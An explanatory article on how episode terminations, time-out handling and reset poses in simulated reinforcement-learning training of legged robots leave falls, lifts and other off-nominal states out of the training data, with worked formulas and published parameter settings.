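# How episode endings and reset poses keep falls, lifts and other unusual states out of legged-robot training data

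## How a walking policy is trained in simulation

Legged robots walk on two legs (humanoids) or four (quadrupeds). In much current research, the program that controls their joints is a neural network, called the policy, which turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. Engineers train the policy with reinforcement learning instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, the network tries actions, a formula scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, describes the standard approach to legged locomotion as training a policy this way in thousands of parallel simulations, then transferring it to a real robot.

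Training is divided into episodes, which are simulated runs that each begin with the robot in a starting pose. An episode ends when it reaches its maximum length, called a time-out, or earlier if the robot meets a termination condition, such as touching the ground with its body. The simulator then returns the robot to a starting pose, usually standing. Under these rules, a robot that has learned to walk spends nearly all of its simulated time on its feet.

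In ordinary use, people pick robots up and hang them from gantries, and robots fall over. If the policy is still running, it keeps sending joint commands in a situation its training may never have included.

NVIDIA's technical report on its robot-training simulator, *Isaac Lab* (2025), argues that data from real robots are biased towards normal conditions and that simulation offers a safe way to prepare for rare and dangerous ones. Whether a training run prepares a robot for those conditions depends on which states its episodes reach. A state here is a full description of the robot at one instant: the position, orientation and velocity of its body, the angle and speed of each joint, and whatever is touching or holding it.

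A nominal state is ordinary standing or walking, with the feet carrying the robot's weight. All other states are off-nominal. A lying robot rests on its belly or side, and an inverted robot is upside down, typically on its back with its legs in the air. A lifted robot has its feet off the ground because a person or machine is carrying it. A hanging robot is suspended from a strap or gantry, and its toes may brush the floor. A pinned robot has its body or a leg held in place by an object or person, so its joints cannot move as commanded.

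### One control step

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained the four-legged ANYmal robot. The main numbers in their set-up still appear in current work. Their policy runs at 50 steps a second, so each step lasts 20 milliseconds.

At each step, the network receives a list of numbers. For robots from the Chinese maker Unitree, the Japanese-language page *環境設定パラメータ(velocity_env_cfg.py)* lists the angular velocity of the body, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the velocity command (how fast to go forwards, sideways and around), the angle of each joint relative to a default pose, the speed of each joint, and the network's previous output. For a quadruped with 12 joints, that makes 45 numbers. The gravity entry shows how the body is tilted. Its vertical component is −1 when the body is upright,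 0 when the robot lies on its side and +1 when it is upside down.

Nothing in this list measures the force under the feet or the height of the body above the floor. A robot hanging upright from a strap produces the same gravity reading as a standing one, so only the joint readings and the small motions of the body can distinguish the two. Rudin and colleagues also supplied the linear velocity of the body and 108 measurements of the surrounding terrain height.

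The network's output is one number per joint, and these numbers are not torques. As *legged_robot_config.py*, the documentation of a training framework for legged robots, sets out, the control software multiplies each number $a$ by a scale factor $\kappa$ and adds the default angle of the joint, which gives a target angle:

$$q^{*} = q_{\text{default}} + \kappa\,a$$

With the Unitree scale factor of 0.25, an output of 1 moves the target by 0.25 radians, about 14 degrees. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller then turns the target into a torque:

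$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle, $\dot q$ its speed, $K_p$ the stiffness and $K_d$ the damping. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second resists movement like a shock absorber. With a stiffness of 10 newton-metres per radian and a damping of 1, a joint that is 0.2 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 0.5 radians a second gets a torque of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 newton-metres. A simulator can also cap the torque at what the motor can deliver. The formula is too simple for ANYmal's elastic actuators, so Rudin and colleagues used a second, separately trained network to compute the torques from the position commands.

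When a leg carries weight, its joints settle short of their targets, at the angle where the spring torque balances the load. Lifting the robot removes that load, so the same command moves the leg further.

### Reward, discounting and the critic

After every control step the simulator computes a reward, a single number that scores the step. Rudin and colleagues add up nine weighted terms. The main one measures how well the robot follows its velocity command,

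$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v^{*}-v\rVert^{2}}{0.25}\right),$$

where $v^{*}$ is the commanded and $v$ the actual horizontal velocity. It equals 1 for a perfect match and falls to 0.37 when the robot is off by half a metre per second. Others penalise vertical bobbing, high joint torques, abrupt changes of target and collisions of the knees or shanks. All nine concern the quality of walking, and none of them rewards getting up from the floor.

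Training does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises a sum over the future in which later rewards count for less. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\,r_1 + \gamma^{2}\,r_2 + \gamma^{3}\,r_3 + \dots\;\middle|\;s_0=s\,\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over many runs of the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies just below 1. A common choice is 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second ahead then counts for 61 per cent of an immediate one, a reward two seconds ahead for 37 per cent, and a reward five seconds ahead for 8 per cent. The policy's planning horizon is thus a matter of seconds. If a fall ends the episode, the sum stops there. As long as the lost steps would have earned positive rewards, this alone makes falling costly, and Rudin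 and colleagues need no separate penalty for it.

No one can compute the value exactly, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic works only during training and never goes onto the robot, which allows it to use quantities that a real robot cannot easily measure; the Unitree configuration gives it the linear velocity of the body and the joint torques. Its job is to provide a yardstick. If an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted for that state, the action has a positive advantage, and the algorithm makes it more likely. In the simplest version the advantage of one step is

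$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The critic can learn to predict an approaching fall from the robot's state, but it cannot predict a time-out, because its inputs don't include the episode's clock. When a run times out, Rudin and colleagues therefore add the critic's estimate of the remaining future reward, as if the robot had kept walking. After a failure, the calculation counts all future reward as zero. Adding the estimate at time-outs raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent on both flat and rough terrain. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports the same effect in a small grid world, where the program learned the best long-run route only after its value estimates continued past the time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of how the design of simulated environments affects learned walking, lists the handling of time limits among the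 choices that matter for the result and notes that researchers often leave it undocumented.

### Thousands of robots at once

A single simulated robot would learn slowly, so simulators run thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics processor. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that every copy goes through at each control step. The software applies the actions and advances the physics in several small increments, usually four of 0.005 seconds each. It checks the termination conditions, computes the rewards and resets every robot whose episode has ended. Then it updates the velocity commands, applies any scheduled disturbances and computes the observations for the next step. *Isaac Lab* uses the same order.

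Because the reset comes before the observation, the network never receives the state that ended the episode as an input. If contact between body and ground ends the episode, the training data contain the stumble and the reward for the last action before the impact, followed by the robot back in its starting pose, but no attempt to act from the ground.

In their main experiment, Rudin and colleagues run 4,096 robots for 24 steps each, about half a second, and use the resulting 98,304 samples to update the policy once. The robots then continue from where they were, so a full episode of 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, spans about 42 updates. Training took less than 20 minutes on one workstation and ended after 1,500 updates. By then the robots had taken about 147 million control steps in total, equivalent to 34 days of walking for a single robot.

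Later setups use many of the same figures. The Unitree configuration also has 4,096 robots, 50 steps a second and 20-second episodes. *PROOF* (2026), a paper on keeping legged robots stable when their terrain perception fails, uses the same step rate and episode length. *Watch Your Step* (2026) trains a Unitree G1 humanoid at 50 steps a second, with 8,192 copies on one graphics card.

Rudin and colleagues vary the ground friction across the copies, add noise to the sensor readings and push each robot every 10 seconds, changing its velocity by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction.

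### Where episodes start, where they end and what lies between

Three definitions make it possible to say exactly which states such a training run contains. The reset distribution $\rho$ gives the probability of each starting state:

$$s_0 \sim \rho$$

The termination set $\mathcal{T}$ collects all states that meet at least one termination condition $c_1,\dots,c_k$:

$$\mathcal{T} = \{\,s : c_1(s)\ \text{or}\ c_2(s)\ \text{or}\ \dots\ \text{or}\ c_k(s)\,\}$$

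In *PROOF*, for instance, an episode ends when it times out, when the robot's body tilts too far, or when the body touches something else. Only tilt and contact define the termination set, because a time-out depends on the clock and can happen in any state.

The third definition describes what happens between start and end. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write the discounted state-visitation distribution in a form equivalent to

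$$d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr\left(s_t=s \mid s_0\sim\rho,\ \pi\right).$$

This formula gives how often each state occurs when the robot starts according to $\rho$ and follows the policy $\pi$, with earlier moments counting for more. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the total equal 1 for runs that never end. If episodes can end early, the probability at time $t$ counts only the runs still going at that time. Training code usually drops the discount weights and treats all samples in a batch equally. This changes how much common states count relative to rare ones, but a state that never occurs has weight zero either way.

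Under this formula, an unusual state can be missing from the data for two reasons. First, the termination set may include the state, such as lying on the ground after a fall, so the episode ends as soon as the robot reaches it. Second, the robot may never reach the state. Hanging from a crane hook breaks no rule about ground contact, but it will not appear in the data if the simulation has no crane and no episode starts with the robot in mid-air.

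### Why unvisited states go untrained

The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In *RSL-RL*, a paper on a robot-learning software library, Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025) call PPO a standard in the field because it is robust and simple. PPO first collects a batch of data with the current policy. It then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of actions with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20 per cent, in one update. PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

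PPO belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods. They change the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\theta}_{\rho}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\right],$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The first expectation is an average over the states that the policy itself visits. A state with a visitation probability of zero contributes nothing to the update, however badly the policy would behave in it.

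Agarwal and colleagues also treat the simplest case, in which the policy is a table with a separate entry for every state. The gradient for each entry is proportional to the probability of visiting that state, so the entry for an unvisited state keeps its initial value. A neural network shares its parameters across all states, so every update for walking also shifts what the policy would do with the robot upside down. The shift may happen to be useful or harmful, and no reward from that state ever corrects it.

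The guarantees that Agarwal and colleagues prove for several basic policy-gradient methods depend on where training starts. For each state, they divide how often the best policy visits it by how often training starts there, and the guarantees weaken as the largest of these ratios grows. They also show that first-order methods cannot avoid such a dependence. The proofs cover finite tables of states and give no figures for walking robots, but they explain why success from a standing start carries so little information about other starts. *Entropy Regularization with Discounted Future State Distribution in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that a policy can be optimal for one starting distribution and not for another, so a controller that never falls from a standing start can earn a perfect score whatever it would do on its back.

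Falls also become rarer in the data as training goes on, because PPO trains only on data collected with the latest policy. Rudin and colleagues found that once their robots had learned to avoid crashes, the simulation ran about twice as fast as in the first minutes, with fewer body and knee contacts to calculate and fewer resets.

PPO can still learn to handle unusual states. In one of the first demonstrations of the algorithm, Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run towards a moving target while cubes pelted it, and to get up after being knocked down, so the episodes included time on the ground.

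## What ends a training episode

Most training set-ups for walking robots combine a time-out with one to three termination conditions. Isaac Lab's *Source code for omni.isaac.lab.managers.termination_manager* records failures separately from time-outs and counts how many episodes each condition ended, so a developer can see whether robots mostly fall over or run out of time.

### How the simulator detects a failure

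Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.terminations* contains ready-made functions for the common conditions. The contact function reads simulated force sensors on body parts that the developer selects, usually the trunk. For each part $b$ it takes the size of the contact force $f_b$ at several recent moments and keeps the largest value. The episode ends if that value exceeds a threshold:

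$$\max_{b}\;\max_{k}\;\lVert f_b(t-k)\rVert > F_{\max}$$

Because the function looks back over recent readings, a short bounce between two control steps can still count.

The tilt function uses the gravity reading that the policy also receives. If $g_z$ is the vertical component of gravity as seen from the body, the tilt angle is

$$\alpha = \arccos(-g_z).$$

The angle ranges from 0 degrees for an upright robot to 180 degrees for one on its back, regardless of which way the robot tilts. With a limit of 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees, the episode ends as soon as $g_z$ rises above −0.70.

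The height function ends the episode when the trunk drops below a minimum height. Isaac Lab measures this height in world coordinates, so the function works only on flat ground. On a staircase, a robot standing normally on a low step could count as fallen. Jiminy, another robot simulator, avoids this problem by measuring the trunk's height from the robot's lowest contact point.

Another five functions end the episode when a joint leaves its permitted range, moves too fast or needs more torque than its motor can supply. Two of them let the developer set the range or the top speed by hand. For the torque check, Isaac Lab compares the torque the controller requested with the torque after the cap. If the two differ, the motor has hit its limit. Many developers prefer to penalise such violations and let the episode continue, as Unitree's settings do for joint angles.

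mjlab's *Terminations* adds a technical safeguard that ends an episode when the physics calculation produces invalid numbers.

Motion tracking, in which a policy learns to follow a recorded whole-body movement, allows a different kind of condition. The simulator can compare the robot with the recording and end the episode when the two drift too far apart. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\lVert p_t-\hat p_t\rVert > \varepsilon,$$

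where $p_t$ is the position of the robot's trunk, $\hat p_t$ the position in the recording and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. Jiminy's documentation considers this form too strict for robots that get pushed or cross uneven ground. A robot that stumbles and recovers would have to hurry to catch up with the recording, and it may have no sensor that tells it where it is. Jiminy therefore also offers a rule that compares how far the robot and the recording have moved over a limited stretch of time.

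A tracking rule allows contact with the ground when the recorded motion includes it. If the recording shows a person lying down, the robot has to lie down to satisfy the rule, whereas a ban on trunk contact would rule out the movement. *Embrace Collisions* (2025), a paper on humanoid motions with large body rotations and unpredictable contacts, notes that earlier humanoid research involved little extreme torso movement, and so counts termination conditions among the components that are hard to design for such motions.

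### Thresholds in published settings

Unitree's training code has separate settings for its quadrupeds and for the G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Two third-party guides document these settings. *環境設定パラメータ(velocity_env_cfg.py)* covers the quadrupeds, and *Parameter Tuning Guide* covers the G1. The table compares both sets of settings with the ANYmal set-up and with LocoMuJoCo's *Unitree H1*, a simulated walking task for a larger Unitree humanoid. A dash means the source lists no such condition.

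| Source | Robot | Contact | Tilt | Height | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | ANYmal, quadruped | trunk touches anything | – | – | 20 s |
| *環境設定パラメータ(velocity_env_cfg.py)* | Unitree quadrupeds | force on trunk above 1 N | above 0.8 rad | – | 20 s |
| *Parameter Tuning Guide* | Unitree G1, humanoid | – | above 0.8 rad | trunk below 0.2 m | 20 s |
| LocoMuJoCo | Unitree H1, humanoid | – | limits on body and back joint | limit on centre of mass | – |

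One newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams, so practically any touch of the trunk ends the episode for the Unitree quadrupeds. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking* uses the same threshold of 1 for another quadruped, the Unitree A1. If a Unitree quadruped touches something with its head, hip, thigh or calf, it loses some reward but the episode continues.

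The G1 has no contact rule, and its reward only penalises ground contact by body parts other than the feet. Its target standing height is 0.78 metres, so the trunk must drop by about three quarters of that height before the height rule applies. A G1 kneeling with its trunk upright can stay in the episode, but one on its hands and knees exceeds the tilt limit because its trunk is horizontal.

Tilt limits vary. The example in mjlab's documentation uses 1.0 radian (57 degrees), while *Tutorial 5*, a lesson on the Menlo robotics forum, uses 70 degrees. A 60-degree lean would end the episode under Unitree's settings, but under the tutorial's the robot could still practise catching itself. According to LocoMuJoCo's documentation, its H1 episodes end when the robot "starts falling", so the data lacks both the rest of the fall and the time on the ground.

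### What counts after the last step

An episode that ends early leaves a question for the learning algorithm: how much reward would have followed? Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation of a widely used interface between simulators and learning algorithms, distinguishes termination from truncation. A termination is an ending that belongs to the task itself, such as a fall. A truncation comes from outside the task, such as a time limit. The target that the critic should learn for the state before the ending is

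$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1-f_t)\,V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $f_t$ is 1 after a failure and 0 in every other case, including a time-out. Only a failure removes the future from the sum.

Suppose a robot walks steadily and earns 1 point per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. When the episode times out, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. This matches the critic's estimate, so the last action has an advantage of zero.

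If the software treats the time-out as a failure, the target is 1. The last action then has an advantage of 1 − 100 = −99, and PPO makes it less likely, even though the robot had not failed.

The mistake also distorts the critic. Since the critic has no clock, it cannot tell the last step from any other step of steady walking, and its estimate becomes an average of conflicting targets. In an episode of 1,000 steps, one step in a thousand has the wrong target. The estimate settles at

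$$V=\frac{1}{1-0.99\times 0.999}\approx 91$$

instead of 100. With episodes of 300 steps it drops to about 75.

The opposite mistake is to treat a fall as a time-out. If the software credits the fallen robot with the 100 points it would have earned by walking on, the fall appears to carry no penalty. The correct calculation gives the action that led to the fall an advantage of −99. A robot trained with this mistake would have to learn to stay upright from the other reward terms alone.

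Older software made these errors easy to make because, before version 0.26, the interface returned a single "done" signal for both kinds of ending. Rudin and colleagues found that popular learning libraries did not distinguish between the two.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* describes how the problem grows as training succeeds. On some tasks, standard PPO at first matched a version that was given the remaining time, then stopped improving. As the robots improve, they reach the time limit more often, so the critic receives more of the conflicting targets. When time limits were handled correctly, a simulated one-legged hopper trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* also reports clear gains from correct handling, especially on two tasks in which the simulated robots reach the time limit more easily.

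If the task really ends at the time limit, a leap that would end in a fall can be the best move. When the same hopper knew the remaining time and rewards after the limit didn't count, it learned to leap forward at the last moment to gain distance. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* compares this to a photo finish. The hopper would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

In Isaac Lab and mjlab, the developer decides whether each condition that ends an episode counts as a failure or a time-out. Gymnasium's documentation classes a robot leaving the permitted area as a truncation. The simulator resets such a robot, but it loses none of its expected future reward.

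### When falling pays

Setting the future to zero punishes a fall only if the future would have been positive. Suppose that a robot loses 0.2 points per step on average, because it cannot yet follow its velocity command and pays penalties for jerky movements. Continuing is worth −0.2/(1 − 0.99) = −20 points. If falling costs 5 points at once and ends the episode, the robot does better by falling. In general, a quick fall is the better choice when

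$$\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{fall}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step and $r_{\text{fall}}$ the reward for the step on which the robot falls. The algorithm then makes the actions that lead to a fall more likely. The danger is greatest early in training, when robots earn little for walking and incur most of the penalties.

Developers can prevent this by adding a constant reward for every step that the robot survives. In the example, an extra 0.3 points per step raises the total from −20 to +10, so the robot no longer gains by falling. The constant doesn't affect the choice between two ways of walking that both keep the robot upright, since both receive the same bonus. Unitree's G1 settings include a survival bonus with a weight of 0.15, alongside 14 penalty terms.

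Another solution is to count every negative reward total as zero, so that staying upright can never be worse than falling. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* has a setting for this, which is on by default. The drawback is that a bad step and a terrible step then get the same score.

### Why developers end episodes early

The best-known argument for ending episodes early comes from *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), a computer animation paper that trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements such as walks, kicks and backflips. An episode ended when certain body parts, such as the torso or head, touched the ground, and the character received no reward for the remaining time.

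Peng and colleagues gave two reasons for the rule. First, it penalizes falling, because a character that falls loses all the reward it could still have earned. Second, they argued that without early termination, the data from the first part of training would consist mostly of characters "struggling on the ground in vain", and much of the network's capacity would go to these situations. They compared this to class imbalance in supervised learning, where a model trained mostly on one category learns little about the others.

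If an untrained robot falls after one second of a 20-second episode and cannot get up, 950 of its 1,000 samples are collected while it is on the ground. With early termination, all of its samples come from the second before the fall, and the same amount of simulation allows 20 attempts at walking instead of one. Early termination also avoids some of the computation for contacts between a fallen body and the ground.

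Jiminy's documentation similarly argues for leaving out samples from hopeless situations, because they add noise to the estimate of how the policy should change. *Tutorial 5* also says the policy should not keep learning from "messy failure motions".

These arguments are strong for the start of training and for tasks that end with a fall. Peng and colleagues also identify early termination as critical to learning their most dynamic skills. But the argument about data depends on the robot being unable to recover, an assumption that Jiminy's documentation states explicitly. Peng and colleagues say only that recovery can be challenging.

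The imbalance also shrinks as the robot learns to walk. If two episodes in a hundred contain a fall, on average halfway through, the robot would spend at most about 1 per cent of its simulated time on the ground, too little to displace much of the walking data. If the termination rule still applies, however, the policy trains on none of those samples.

Ending an episode at a tilt of 46 degrees also removes the last part of every serious stumble, including stumbles from which a quick step could have saved the robot. The *Parameter Tuning Guide* recommends a higher limit for developers who want the G1 to recover from larger tilts. The algorithm assigns zero future reward to every state beyond the limit, so the critic never learns which falls leave the robot in a better position to get up.

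What happens after a failed backflip may not matter for an animated character, but it does for a real robot, whose policy may still be running after the fall.

### Endings with a probability

A normal failure removes the robot's future reward and returns the robot to a starting pose, while a time-out only resets the robot. *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that reduces the future reward without a reset.

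They wanted the four-legged Solo-12 robot to respect more than 60 limits, for example on joint torque, joint speed and the force of its footfalls. The simplest approach would remove all future reward as soon as the robot violated any of them. Chane-Sane and colleagues object that this gives the robot almost no information about how to get back within the limits, because every violation has the same result. Their method instead calculates a termination probability from the size of the violation:

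$$\delta=\max_i\;p_i^{\max}\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

$c_i^{+}$ is how far the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the worst violations in recent batches. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability that a violation of limit $i$ can produce. The algorithm then multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by $1-\delta$.

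If a joint exceeds its torque limit by half the recent maximum violation and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25, the termination probability is 0.125, so a future reward of 100 points falls to 87.5. If the violation lasts ten steps, only about 26 per cent of the later reward remains. The simulation continues during the violation, so the robot can correct the problem, and it loses less reward if it does so quickly. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise a violation could benefit the robot by shrinking a future loss.

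Chane-Sane and colleagues set the maximum termination probability, $p_i^{\max}$, to 1 for trunk or knee contact and for excessive foot forces. For the other limits, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which gives the robot more room to explore early on. These include the limit on trunk orientation, which applies only on flat ground, whereas Unitree's settings end the episode when the trunk reaches a fixed angle.

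"CaT: Constraints as Terminations for Legged Locomotion Reinforcement Learning" compared the methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each. Two versions with only strict endings earned no reward. N-P3O, an established method for learning under constraints, earned 593 points and exceeded a torque limit 8 per cent of the time. CaT earned 683 points and exceeded a limit 0.5 per cent of the time. The result supports graded endings for a task with dozens of limits. It is weaker evidence about set-ups with only two or three termination conditions, where robots clearly can learn to walk with strict endings.

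*SoloParkour* (2024) applies the same method to a robot that uses camera images to climb over obstacles. It takes the square root of each violation before calculating the probability, which makes the method less sensitive to extreme values. A violation at 1 per cent of the recent maximum then counts as 10 per cent.

CaT gives robots practice correcting excessive torque, speed or tilt. It gives them little incentive to get up from the ground, because trunk contact can still remove all future reward. A lower termination probability for falls would leave some reward to gain by recovering.

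### Robots that leave the ground

The usual conditions cover falls, but a robot that someone lifts and holds upright may meet none of them. Its trunk is level, so the tilt rule doesn't apply. It is higher than usual, but the height rules in Isaac Lab and in Unitree's G1 settings have only a lower limit. Whether the contact rule applies depends on how the simulation lifts the robot. If a simulated hand lifts it by the trunk, the contact force would exceed the 1 newton limit. A force applied directly to the body involves no contact, so the episode would continue until the time-out.

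Jiminy includes a rule that would end such an episode. It calculates the distance between the ground and each point where the robot can make contact, usually on the feet, and takes the smallest:

$$\min_i\,(z_i-h_i)\,n_i > h_{\max}$$

Here $z_i$ is the height of contact point $i$ and $h_i$ is the height of the ground below it. The factor $n_i$ corrects for the slope of the ground and equals 1 on a flat floor. The episode ends if the lowest contact point is more than $h_{\max}$ above the ground.

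The rule is meant to discourage jumping. According to Jiminy's documentation, a jumping robot can frighten people nearby and damage its hardware, and its movements are hard to predict or repeat. Jumps also tend to transfer poorly from simulation to reality. The rule applies equally to a robot that jumped and one that was lifted, so a developer who wants to train a robot for being carried would have to switch the rule off or raise the limit. Jiminy also allows a grace period at the start of an episode, during which the rule has no effect.

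## Where the next episode starts

After a fall or a time-out, the simulator draws the robot's next state from the reset distribution. In most walking tasks, the robot starts the new episode standing still.

### The standing reset

*環境設定パラメータ(velocity_env_cfg.py)* lists the reset for Unitree's quadrupeds. The simulator begins with a stored default state, in which the trunk is upright at a preset height and the joints are at their standing angles. It shifts the trunk by up to 0.5 metres along each horizontal axis, turns it to a random heading and sets its velocity to zero:

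$$x_0=x_d+U(-0.5,0.5),\quad y_0=y_d+U(-0.5,0.5),\quad z_0=z_d$$

$$\psi_0=U(-\pi,\pi),\quad \phi_0=\theta_0=0,\quad q_0=q_{\text{default}}$$

$U$ stands for a random number from the given range, with all values equally likely. The subscript $d$ marks the default position. The angles are heading ($\psi$), sideways tilt or roll ($\phi$), and forward or backward tilt, called pitch ($\theta$).

The settings leave out roll and pitch. According to *isaaclab.envs.mdp*, Isaac Lab's documentation for the reset functions, any axis missing from the developer's list gets a value of zero, so a developer who wants tilted starts has to add roll or pitch to the list.

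The reset function multiplies each joint's default angle by a random factor, but Unitree sets both ends of that factor's range to 1.0, so every joint starts at its default angle. The function also multiplies each joint's default speed by a random factor between −1 and 1, so a joint whose default speed is zero still starts at rest.

Other training code varies the joints more. Rofunc, a robot-learning library, includes NVIDIA's code for training ANYmal on rough terrain. The table compares it with the Unitree settings and two other frameworks. A dash means the source gives no value.

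| Source | Robot | Heading | Joint angles | Joint speeds | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *環境設定パラメータ(velocity_env_cfg.py)* | Unitree quadrupeds | random | default | zero | up to 0.5 m/s per axis, every 5–10 s |
| Rofunc | ANYmal | fixed | 0.5–1.5 × default | up to 0.1 rad/s | up to 1 m/s per axis, at a fixed interval |
| MushroomRL | Unitree A1 | – | 0.5–1.5 × default | zero | – |
| LeggedGym-Ex | default settings | fixed | near default | – | – |

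When a reset multiplies default joint angles by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, a joint with a default of 0.8 radians starts between 0.4 and 1.2 radians. A joint with a default of zero always starts at zero. Isaac Lab has a second function that adds a random offset instead, which also varies the starting angle of those joints.

Rofunc draws a separate factor for each joint, so one leg may start nearly straight and another deeply bent. The feet then land at different moments, and the robot has to recover its balance in the first few steps. LeggedGym-Ex's *add new robot* gives robustness as the reason for its small random joint offsets. But the trunk starts level in Unitree's settings and LeggedGym-Ex's defaults, and Rofunc uses the same stored orientation at every reset.

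### What varies between episodes

On flat ground, the random position and heading in Unitree's reset make no difference to the policy, because its inputs do not show where the robot is or which way it faces. Even with thousands of robots facing in all directions, every episode therefore begins with the same readings, apart from sensor noise and the velocity command.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning natural locomotion behaviors for humanoid robots using human knowledge*, trained a simulated Valkyrie humanoid to walk. They warn that starting every episode in the same state fills the data with states close to that one. They also argue that ending episodes early makes the data more diverse, because robots reset more often. That benefit depends on how varied the reset states are, since more frequent resets to the same standing pose mostly add samples of standing.

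Developers vary the physics, a practice called domain randomisation, far more than they vary the starting pose. Unitree's settings randomise the friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.2. At 0.3, a foot slips once the sideways force on it exceeds 30 per cent of the force pressing it down. The settings also change the trunk's mass by −1 to +3 kilograms.

The simulator draws these values when training begins, so each copy of the robot keeps its friction and mass for the whole run. Isaac Lab's documentation recommends changing masses only at this point, because the function uses the CPU instead of the GPU. Other built-in functions vary joint friction, joint limits, the controller's stiffness and damping, and the strength and direction of gravity.

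All this changes how the robot responds to a command. It makes some stumbles more likely, since a foot slips more easily on a smooth floor, but it does not put the robot on its side.

Terrain can add more variety. The documented Unitree configuration uses only flat ground, but developers can switch on slopes with a gradient of up to 0.4, or about 22 degrees, and stairs with steps of 5 to 23 centimetres. Each slope surrounds a level platform 2 metres wide, and each staircase surrounds one 3 metres wide. A robot that starts within half a metre of the centre therefore stands on level ground and reaches the slope or stairs only if it walks there.

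Isaac Lab does offer a reset function with much wider coverage, which draws the orientation of the trunk from all possible rotations. Under such a draw, the chance that the tilt stays below an angle $\alpha$ is

$$P(\text{tilt}<\alpha)=\frac{1-\cos\alpha}{2}.$$

If a developer switched to this reset function but kept Unitree's tilt limit of 0.8 radians, 15 per cent of episodes would start within the limit and the other 85 per cent would end at the first termination check. Starting from fallen poses therefore requires changing the termination rules as well as the reset.

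### Random pushes

Once a robot can walk reliably, random pushes are its main source of disturbed states. In these simulators, the software applies a push by changing the trunk's velocity between two control steps, with no hand or object involved.

Rofunc replaces the robot's horizontal velocity with a random value of up to 1 metre per second along each axis, so the size of the disturbance depends on how the robot was moving. A robot walking at 1 metre per second changes velocity by 2 metres per second at once if the new value is −1 along the same axis, but is barely disturbed if the new value is close to its current velocity. Rofunc pushes all robots at the same step, whereas Unitree's settings apply pushes at random intervals of 5 to 10 seconds, or about two in a full 20-second episode.

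A simple model of balance shows what such a push demands. It treats the robot as a mass on a weightless leg. To come to rest, the robot must place a foot ahead of its trunk at a distance of

$$d=v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}},$$

where $v$ is the velocity after the push, $h$ the height of the trunk and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Rofunc's target height for ANYmal is 0.52 metres. At 1 metre per second, the foot has to land 23 centimetres ahead, and at 0.5 metres per second about 12 centimetres. A quick step of that length is well within a walking robot's abilities.

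Rudin and colleagues' training run covered 34 simulated days with one push every 10 seconds, or roughly 295,000 pushes. These pushes add states between steady walking and the termination limits to the training data. If a push tips the robot beyond a limit, the episode ends, so even a very strong push gives no practice at getting up.

The usual pushes also act only horizontally, on the trunk, for an instant. A person who grabs a robot's leg or leans on its back applies a sustained force that the robot cannot escape with a step. Isaac Lab's push function also accepts vertical and rotational velocities, and a separate function applies random forces and torques to individual body parts. Unitree's settings use only the two horizontal axes of the push.

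Exploration also disturbs the robot during training, because the policy adds random variation to its actions. Peng and colleagues trained their animated characters without any pushes, then tested them by pushing on the pelvis for 0.2 seconds. The walking character withstood 240 newtons from behind and 300 from the side, and the running character withstood 720 from behind. Peng and colleagues suspect that exploration noise accounts for much of this robustness.

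The character weighs 45 kilograms, so 240 newtons for 0.2 seconds would change its velocity by about

$$\Delta v=\frac{240\times0.2}{45}\approx1.1\ \text{m/s}$$

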